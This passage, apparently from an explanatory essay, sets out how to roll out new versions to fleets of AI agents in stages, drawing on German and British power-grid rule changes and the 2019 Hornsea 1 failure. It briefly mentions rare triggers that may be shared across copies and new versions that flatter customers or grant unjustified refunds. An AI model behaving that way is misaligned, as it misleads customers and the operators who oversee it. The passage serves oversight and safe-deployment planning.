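The waiting time depends on how often triggers occur. If a trigger occurs at random about once every ten days, the operator has to wait 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing it. Some triggers are too rare to wait for, so the operator should also repeat the earlier search for shared triggers on the new version. Copies stop working while they restart, so each batch must be small enough for the other copies to take over its work.

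The order of the stages depends on whether the existing settings or the change itself poses the greater danger. Germany planned to retrofit its largest solar systems first because that would remove the most risk per visit. A new model version should usually go first to copies whose mistakes do little harm, but these should cover every main type of task. If the first 100 copies only answer simple questions, operators won't learn how the new version handles refunds.

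During each stage, the operator gives similar tasks to both versions and compares what they do. Small differences take many tasks to detect. If the old version cancels 1% of orders and the new one 2%, the operator needs about 2,300 orders on each version for an 80% chance of finding the difference. The comparison should also include events in which many copies acted together, because an update can make the copies cancel at the same moment without changing the average. Customer ratings are useful, but OpenAI's experience suggests also checking separately for flattery, unjustified refunds and other behaviour that customers may like.

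An operator also needs a tested way to return to the old version. The update program should run separately from the agent, so it can replace the agent even if the agent crashes. In the first stage, the operator can return some copies to the old version and time how long this takes. The operator may find that the old version can't read data saved by the new one, or that the supplier has withdrawn the old model. Returning to the old version doesn't recover money that copies have already paid out, so irreversible actions need tighter limits while the new version is on trial.

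Finally, the operator checks that the change took effect in the field. British rule changes didn't ensure that every generator got new settings, and Ofgem criticized the system operator for relying too heavily on owners' assurances that large plants met the rules. An operator of AI agents can send a harmless test event to 300 randomly chosen copies. If all respond correctly, the operator can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the fleet still responds in the old way. The sample must be drawn from all running copies, including any that customers run on their own computers.

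Some customers may refuse or forget to update. Payments and penalties helped in Germany and Britain, and a software supplier can also refuse to serve old versions. But a single cutoff date for everyone would stop all the remaining old copies at once. The supplier should stagger the dates and keep the number of copies stopping on any one day below the reserve.

### When stages take too long

When a security fault is urgent, following the full schedule can be more dangerous than the update. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw and will do €10,000 of damage an hour until the operator updates the fleet. Suppose also that an emergency update has a 1% chance of stopping every copy, which would cost €2 million, and that a one-hour trial would catch 80% of such failures.

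| Method | Expected damage by attackers | Expected cost of a failed update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update everything at once | €0 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| One-hour trial, then everything | €10,000 | €4,000 | €14,000 |
| Stages over 30 days | €7.2 million | less than €4,000 | about €7.2 million |

With these figures, the short trial is the best choice. If the attackers caused €50,000 of damage an hour, updating everything at once would be better. Even then, the operator should test the update on a few isolated copies while preparing the release, since this adds no delay.

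Sometimes the operator can gain time by switching off only the vulnerable function. If the flaw is in a tool that reads email attachments, the copies can continue their other work without that tool while the operator rolls out the update in stages. Switching off the tool also changes every copy at once, so the operator has to check that staff can handle the attachments in the meantime.

Operators can easily misjudge how long a correction can wait. Before the British power cut, simulations had shown problems with the voltage control at the Hornsea 1 wind farm at its full planned output of 1,200 MW. The manufacturer had proposed a software update, which the operator, Ørsted, planned to install on 13 August. On 9 August, ten minutes before the lightning strike, the control became unstable without any loss of output. After the strike it failed at 799 MW, a level at which the simulations had predicted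 no problems. Ørsted installed the update the next day.
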